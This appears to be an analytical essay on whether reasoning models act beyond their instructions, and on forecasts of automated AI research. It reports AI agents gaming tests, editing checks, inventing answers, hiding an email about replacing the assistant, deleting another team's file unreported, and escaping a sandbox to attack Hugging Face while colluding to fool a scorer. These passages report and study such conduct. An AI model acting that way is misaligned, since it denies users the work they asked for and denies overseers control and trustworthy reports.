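A pull request is a proposed change that people can review before it joins the main code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports the 128 pull requests along with automated testing and human review. The team replaced one component at a time, and Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports 135 releases along the way. This gave people many more chances to stop or redirect the work than a single merge would have. If the pull requests covered all the new Rust code, they still averaged over 6,000 lines each.

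GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only "in a narrow sense", because teammates of Toub, the engineer, reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the runtime. But no person read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks on the project, about a fifth of its length.

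Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs, because the old program serves as a specification and its tests can check the new one, although agents may miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder because people often discover what they want by trying it. People have also given agents a lot of freedom to build new software. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which three engineers directed Codex, starting with no human-written code. In five months, the project reached about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. All three projects come from companies that sell coding agents, and companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

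### Why usage data cannot isolate reasoning

These records are good evidence that some people now let agents work for long stretches without approving each step, especially when a person has chosen the goal and tests can check the result. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause. Anthropic launched Claude Code on the same day as its first reasoning model, so there are no Claude Code records from before that model to compare against. The follow-up study adjusted for model family but not for how much the model reasoned.

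Reasoning can also lengthen a turn without anyone giving the agent more freedom. If a model thinks for 20 seconds instead of two before each of ten actions, the turn takes three minutes longer with the same permissions. If better reasoning lets the agent find the answer in fewer actions, the turn may get shorter even if the user trusts the agent more.

The products have changed as well. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani lists features of Claude Code and Codex such as background sessions, scheduled tasks and automatic review. These make it easier to leave an agent running, whatever model it uses.

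A developer could isolate the effect of reasoning by randomly assigning users to different reasoning-effort settings on the same model, with the same tools and default permissions. If users with higher settings came to approve fewer actions by hand than the others, reasoning would be a cause of the extra freedom. The trial would have to last for months, because in Anthropic's data the use of auto-approval rises over hundreds of sessions.

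## Whether reasoning models act beyond their instructions

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards any route to a high score, including unintended ones. In the discount example, an agent can make the failing test pass by correcting the price calculation or by editing the test to expect the wrong total. If the verifiable reward depends only on whether the test passes, both attempts score 1.

Suppose a model attempts the repair eight times during training. One attempt corrects the calculation, one edits the test and six fail. Under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, both successes get an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces the edit as strongly as the real repair. If the fault is too hard for the model to repair, the edit may be the only success, and its advantage rises to +2.65. Training on hard tasks can therefore strongly reinforce cheating when the checker has a loophole.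 It also reinforces the reasoning that led to the edit.

Reasoning could also make a model less likely to exceed its instructions, since it can use its chain of thought to compare a planned action with them or decide to ask the user first. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that thinking for longer should make a model reconsider if it cheats by habit and its reasoning is mostly well-behaved, but should increase cheating if the model arrives at the cheat by reasoning.

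### Before and after reasoning training

Bondarenko and colleagues showed reasoning models cheating at chess, and Malmqvist showed them cheating at noughts and crosses, but each study used a single toy game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues later built a more varied set of eight settings. They counted a model as gaming a task when it scored highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend.

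| Setting | What counted as gaming the task |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description was missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommended a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
| Programming (easy and hard) | Passing every test, including one that expected a wrong answer |
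| Multiple choice (two settings) | Choosing a wrong or harmful answer because it would score highly |

In one data-entry run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarise an article but found an empty file. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary.

The researchers compared four pairs of models, with the second model in each pair trained from the first. In three pairs, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the first was an ordinary model and the second a reasoning model. In the fourth, from the OLMo family, the first model had already learned to imitate the output of reasoning models. Gaming was more common in the second model of every pair, by 32% for OLMo, 56% for DeepSeek and 170% in the pair with the largest rise. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%.

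On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. All these models were trained on mathematics and programming during reinforcement learning, so the effect was largest where the test most resembled the training. This is consistent with models learning to cheat from flawed rewards. Anthropic has also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because its training had rewarded such code.

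Part of the increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models without the reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. Suppose a model gets far enough to cheat in half its runs and cheats in 20% of those, for an overall rate of 10%. If training lets it get that far every time, the rate doubles to 20% even though the model is no more inclined to cheat when it can. Greater ability is less likely to explain an increase in the two multiple-choice settings, because choosing an answer takes little skill. Gaming rose on average in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of those two.

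This is the best available evidence that reasoning training encourages unrequested action. It does not show which part of the training is responsible, because the researchers could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for cheating or had learned a style of reasoning that leads to it. The settings also exclude long programming jobs and extended computer use, where agents have the most opportunity to exceed their instructions.

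### More thinking by the same model

R1 differs from V3 in its training and writes much more before it acts. To separate the effect of thinking from that of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six reasoning models at low and high effort. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If effort had no effect and the six results were independent, the chance of all six rates rising would be 1 in 64, so there is probably a small effect.

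The effect varied, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also gamed their tasks at least as often with reasoning off as at any other level of reasoning. For them, a little reasoning seems to have reduced gaming, but more did not reduce it further.

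AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests why reasoning does not reliably keep models within their instructions. In the hacking exercises, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and the rules limit how it may do so. Some models broke these rules by searching the internet for the solution or attacking systems outside the exercise, often without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step that broke the rules.

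In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI later asked models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Reasoning can keep a model within its instructions only if the model thinks about the rule at the right moment and gives it enough weight, and a larger token budget doesn't guarantee either.

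### Goal-directedness

Another concern is that reasoning might make an agent pursue its goal more single-mindedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They consider excessive goal-directedness a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. Such means could include instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with many other goals.

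Their measure compares an agent's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, an agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the agent's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The agent gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. The researchers calculated the achievable height by testing how accurately the agent could estimate a block's height when that was its only task.

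The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The models were therefore more prone to make too little effort than to pursue their goals too hard.

However, these results don't show whether reasoning changes goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but left them out because the models kept inventing the results of their own actions instead of waiting for the environment to respond. The measure is also closer to how capable an agent is without help than to whether it takes actions nobody requested. An agent that carefully measures every block is highly goal-directed, but it oversteps only if it also ignores limits on how it may reach the goal.

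A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested one agent in environments with several goals. The agent coped well when it had to reach an instrumental goal first and when the researchers changed the environment without making it harder. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task could affect its behaviour. An agent may therefore stray from its instructions because irrelevant cues distract it, as well as because it pursues its goal too persistently.

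### Instructions and the example of other agents

If cheating comes from a misunderstanding of the rules, clearer instructions should stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately without searching for the answer, and the third also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

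All but one of the models cheated under the first prompt. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating would have made them look much more capable than they were. The strictest prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, which shows that plain instructions can prevent much of it. Some of the original cheating may have been a reasonable reading of a prompt that did not forbid web searches, but the cheating that continued under the strictest prompt is harder to excuse.

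Kouremetis also reports that the prompts increased cheating in four models. Judging by the number of runs, each model attempted each task once with each prompt, so each of those results is based on 23 attempts and could easily be due to chance.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got similar results with their own prompts. Telling models not to use a particular exploit cut gaming to almost nothing in the sales setting but had less effect in programming. In data entry, telling models to skip any task they could not solve cut the share of runs with an invented answer to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Real users would find it harder to write such prompts, because they rarely know in advance which loopholes an agent might find.

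Other agents' behaviour can influence an agent more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

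Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected. When it was labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no submissions to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

The experiments varied what agents saw, so unlike comparisons between models, they can establish what caused these strong effects. They also show how much a model's measured rate of cheating can depend on the situation.

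### A wide spread among reasoning models

Current reasoning models differ considerably in their behavior, which suggests that reasoning is not the main cause of unrequested action. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging results for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range of results.

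| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

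The exact ranking is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither the statistical uncertainty nor this possible conflict of interest could plausibly account for a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The large differences among reasoning models suggest that a developer's other choices matter a great deal, including how carefully it closes loopholes in its training tasks, what it rewards besides success, and how it trains the model to treat users' limits. Even within Google, Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning training raised gaming in four pairs of models, because reinforcement learning may raise the rate by default while further training can lower it again.

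AISI reached a similar view from its hacking exercises. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but the frequency did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. Its figures are minimums because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

OpenAI tested whether its reasoning models go beyond the target they have permission to attack when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. It reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra is also better than Sol at hacking, so an agent can become more capable of working unaided while becoming less likely to overstep.

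A model that scores 0% on a test of 100 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. OpenAI also designed this test in response to an incident involving its own agents, so Astra's result may be better evidence about similar situations than about unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan's low scores for later Astra and Sol models make it less likely that the improvement is confined to OpenAI's own tests.

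Another OpenAI test used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added its automatic review of actions, the rate fell to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Adding the review to Sol therefore reduced bad outcomes almost as much as switching to Astra did. Both changes benefit users, but the review is part of the harness, and it blocks oversteps without making the model less inclined to attempt them.

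All such tests could overstate how well a model behaves if it recognises them as tests and behaves better as a result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation, although they may sometimes have noticed without writing it down. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which helps prevent models from memorising answers but doesn't stop them from recognising a test.

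### Long runs and real incidents

A low rate of unrequested actions matters more the longer an agent works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping with each action, and the actions are independent, its chance of overstepping at least once is about 1% over ten actions and 63% over a thousand.

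OpenAI gave a few of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Reasoning may therefore increase the total number of times agents overstep their instructions by helping them keep working, even if it doesn't make any single action riskier.

The incident behind Astra's scope test happened in July 2026, when, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This was reward hacking on a large scale, because the agents used means nobody had authorised to get the score they had been told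 to pursue. Vaid's results suggest how contact between agents could have helped it spread.

In September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, with internet access blocked. An overstep during training is a particular concern because further training makes the model more likely to repeat it if it raises the model's score.

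Both incidents involved reasoning models, but this is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause, because nearly all work at the leading companies involves such models. The incidents do show that agents sometimes act beyond their instructions outside tests designed to elicit this, and that the consequences can reach other organisations.

Everyday oversteps seem less dramatic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, though a complaint could fall into several categories. The model rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of cases and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%.

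Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that followed instructions. Without a count of uneventful sessions, the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. But it does suggest that tests of reward hacking miss much of what bothers users, because an agent can do far more than its user wanted even when it has no score to maximise.

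## How researchers and commentators judge the implications

Researchers who look at the same evidence disagree about how soon agents could run whole projects, whether the gains will extend to work that no program can score, who will be able to afford the agents, and whether anyone should build highly autonomous ones at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, left the first question open, calling it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow, continue at the same pace, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Several well-informed people have since come to expect the dramatic speed-up.

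### From o1 to automated research

Soon after o1 appeared, some AI safety researchers argued that it had removed one of the last hard barriers to general AI. They thought of agency as prediction plus decision. Pre-training had turned computation into better predictions, and o1 seemed to turn it into better decisions. Spending per query could also rise greatly, because a typical query cost about a cent, while people would pay millions of dollars, roughly 100 million times as much, to solve some problems.

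Sceptics replied that this was reading a great deal into a marketing post. They could also have pointed out that o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and code but hardly better at creative writing.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours on software tasks like METR's. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably.

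Cotra also argued that very long tasks may not pose a new kind of difficulty. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a year-long one nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If long projects can be divided this way, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others completing the pieces. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

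The revised forecast may have gone too far, since METR's November result of about a working week is closer to her January forecast. However, the tasks had changed by then, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

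Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof but shows very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, whereas AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model, and they can test whether it works. He cites a researcher he knows who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel expects agents to find many such improvements by patiently combining known ideas.

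Another critic, Cindy Wu, pointed out that someone first has to define a measure that is worth improving and hard to game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers already use such a measure, the loss on text kept out of training. He adds that good learning methods carry over to other areas. Developers first worked on reasoning models with school mathematics and simple programs, and the models then became useful for much else.

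In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o and o1 had the same pre-training loss, so an automated researcher guided by loss alone would have found no benefit from the training that produced o1. Patel suggests other measures, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, but people still have to choose among them.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Patel's forecast also draws on an investigation by METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

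The table shows how fast METR thinks capabilities have improved since October 2025, as a multiple of the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
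| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the rate is only 1.3 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

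Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from using it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a benchmark index and on trust in METR, although METR was free to disclose how much was missing.

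Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure is broader than METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks.

Cotra did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic improvements, which get more out of the same compute, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose each normally supplies half of progress. If training compute grows as before, algorithmic improvements must come x times as fast for total progress to double:

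0.5 + 0.5x = 2, so x = 3

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the rate with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for the rate increasing 2 to 3 times, which would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

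The result depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour had a weight of 70% and compute 30%, the same tripling would need a roughly fivefold increase in labour.

A large speed-up also doesn't prove that agents do research alone, because a researcher who closely directs many agents could be just as productive as one who leaves them to work. Anthropic's data, which Patel cites, come closer to measuring how much freedom agents are given. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

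### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

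Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will run for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will use a fixed pool of compute and data so much better that it makes many years of progress in months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such rapid progress above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects current weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, to disappear quickly after that.

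A small difference in assumptions can separate these views. Suppose the next doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 20% more time, because good ideas run out faster than AI improves at finding them, ten doublings take 26 years. One year of faster progress at one company is evidence that AI can speed up research, but it is little evidence of whether later doublings will take less time or more. Kokotajlo's forecast requires doublings to keep getting shorter, so Erdil's lower odds seem easier to defend on the public evidence.

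### Progress where answers can be checked

Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's judgement tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. The best argument for caution is that no program can check during training whether a model chose a good new research direction, and people may need months to find out.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on such tasks to be hard to establish. DeepSeek's practice tasks also improved its model's use of unfamiliar tools, which supports Patel's claim that training in one area helps in others. But programs could also check the results of the tasks that used unfamiliar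 tools, so the improvement is not evidence of better judgement.

Naam argues that AI performance on work inside the companies is already falling behind the forecasts. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google reported. Some gap was to be expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks, but that less easily explains why the gap is widening. The widening suggests that some of the progress on clean tasks has so far not reached everyday work.

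Zhu and Cai raise a different objection, which would apply even if horizons were growing equally fast everywhere. They argue that a longer horizon supports a claim about capability but not a general claim of "durable autonomy". The tasks are comparatively clean, many uses need a success rate far above 50%, and the time a person needs for a task is not the time an agent can safely go unattended. Repeated tasks need even higher reliability, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at a daily job has only a 17% chance of getting through eight days without a failure.

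They distinguish three kinds of improvement that people often call autonomy:

- **Competence:** the model chooses better actions or recovers from more errors.
- **Coverage:** the harness gives it more tools, applications or devices.
- **Assurance:** people and software get better at authorising actions, checking results and repairing damage.

The work they reviewed often had more direct evidence for the first two than for the third. Reasoning mainly improves competence. It can't give an agent permission, and a model's assessment of its own success isn't an independent check.

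One reply is that people can add checks around a model, as Sumner did for Bun with reviewing agents and a very large test suite. These checks worked well enough to finish the project, but they depended on an existing program that defined correct behaviour. Zhu and Cai's point is strongest for work without such a program.

### The cost of thinking

Reasoning costs money each time a model runs. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 essay, Ord argues that the consequences depend on how developers use the extra compute. If they use it to serve users, the first systems to match human experts could be too expensive to run in large numbers. Stolen or openly published models would be less useful to people without many chips, and laws that regulate models above a threshold of training compute would not account for abilities that come from compute used when a model runs.

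If developers use the reasoning to train the next model, the effects could be quite different, because the developer would pay for it once instead of every user paying for it. Ord considers this a possible route to recursive self-improvement, though there is little evidence yet that the gains continue from one generation of models to the next.

Recent spending supports Ord's point about access more than the idea that agents are too expensive to be worth using. According to Patel, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a researcher would use $1.75 million over 250 working days. Few employers could pay this, even if the work justified it. Yet the tokens for the Bun rewrite cost about $165,000, probably much less than paying three engineers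 for a year, which Sumner thought the rewrite would otherwise have required.

The early 2026 forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly was also based on cost. It expected reinforcement learning to take up more of developers' computing, and the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to seven. Even if this were right, the gains from the faster period would last. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes the horizon about 116 times as long, compared with 11 times at the slower rate. The forecast also allowed that AI might speed up research enough to offset the rising cost. METR's measurements for November show no slowdown, and METR's work at Anthropic makes this outcome more plausible. The reasoning about cost may still be correct, since faster research could be hiding the effect.

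### The case against highly autonomous agents

Some researchers mainly question whether people should want such agents. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues argued that current training methods could give very capable agents goals that nobody intended, including self-preservation. They proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with uncertainty estimates from both. The system could help with research and serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another agent's proposed action would do harm.

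A software harness can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result back. Bengio's proposal therefore needs limits on how people use the system as well as a different way of building it.

OpenAI's automatic review of actions greatly reduced bad outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some support to the idea of a guardrail. The reviewer was not a Scientist AI, so the result supports checking actions in general rather than Bengio's particular design.

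Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face object to giving up control to AI systems, whatever goals the systems have. In their 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they describe a scale that runs from simple text processing to fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code beyond the limits developers set. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that full autonomy is not worth those risks. They favour agents that leave people some control.

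Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, because an unsupervised agent with only a calculator can do little harm. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is more convincing when the tools stay the same. An agent that can send payments without asking can do more damage than the same agent waiting for approval. Zhu and Cai would give an agent more freedom where there is evidence that people can limit its authority, detect its failures and recover from them. This would let companies do more useful work with agents, but it depends on the companies' containment holding. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

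Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would pause work on better algorithms for frontier AI until security and alignment are ready, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

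Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Much of this disagreement comes from the forecasts, since a pause now would provide less safety if dangerous systems were 15 years away. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to acting before a danger is certain. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, yet finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR is right, a company with full access to its own data can cross such a threshold without recognising it.

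### Whose forecasts have held up

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months.

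| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Median AI researcher: when AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |
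| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours. He attributes his misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which led him to forecast a pace between the old and new ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar mistake more recently. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

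This record is a good reason to discount confident predictions that progress on tests is about to stall. It is a weaker guide to agents' autonomy, because most of the forecasts concern results that a program or a mathematician can check. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Judgments of *AI 2027*'s accuracy depend heavily on the measure used. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam finds its time horizons more than 100 times too long for the work that OpenAI and Google give their own agents.
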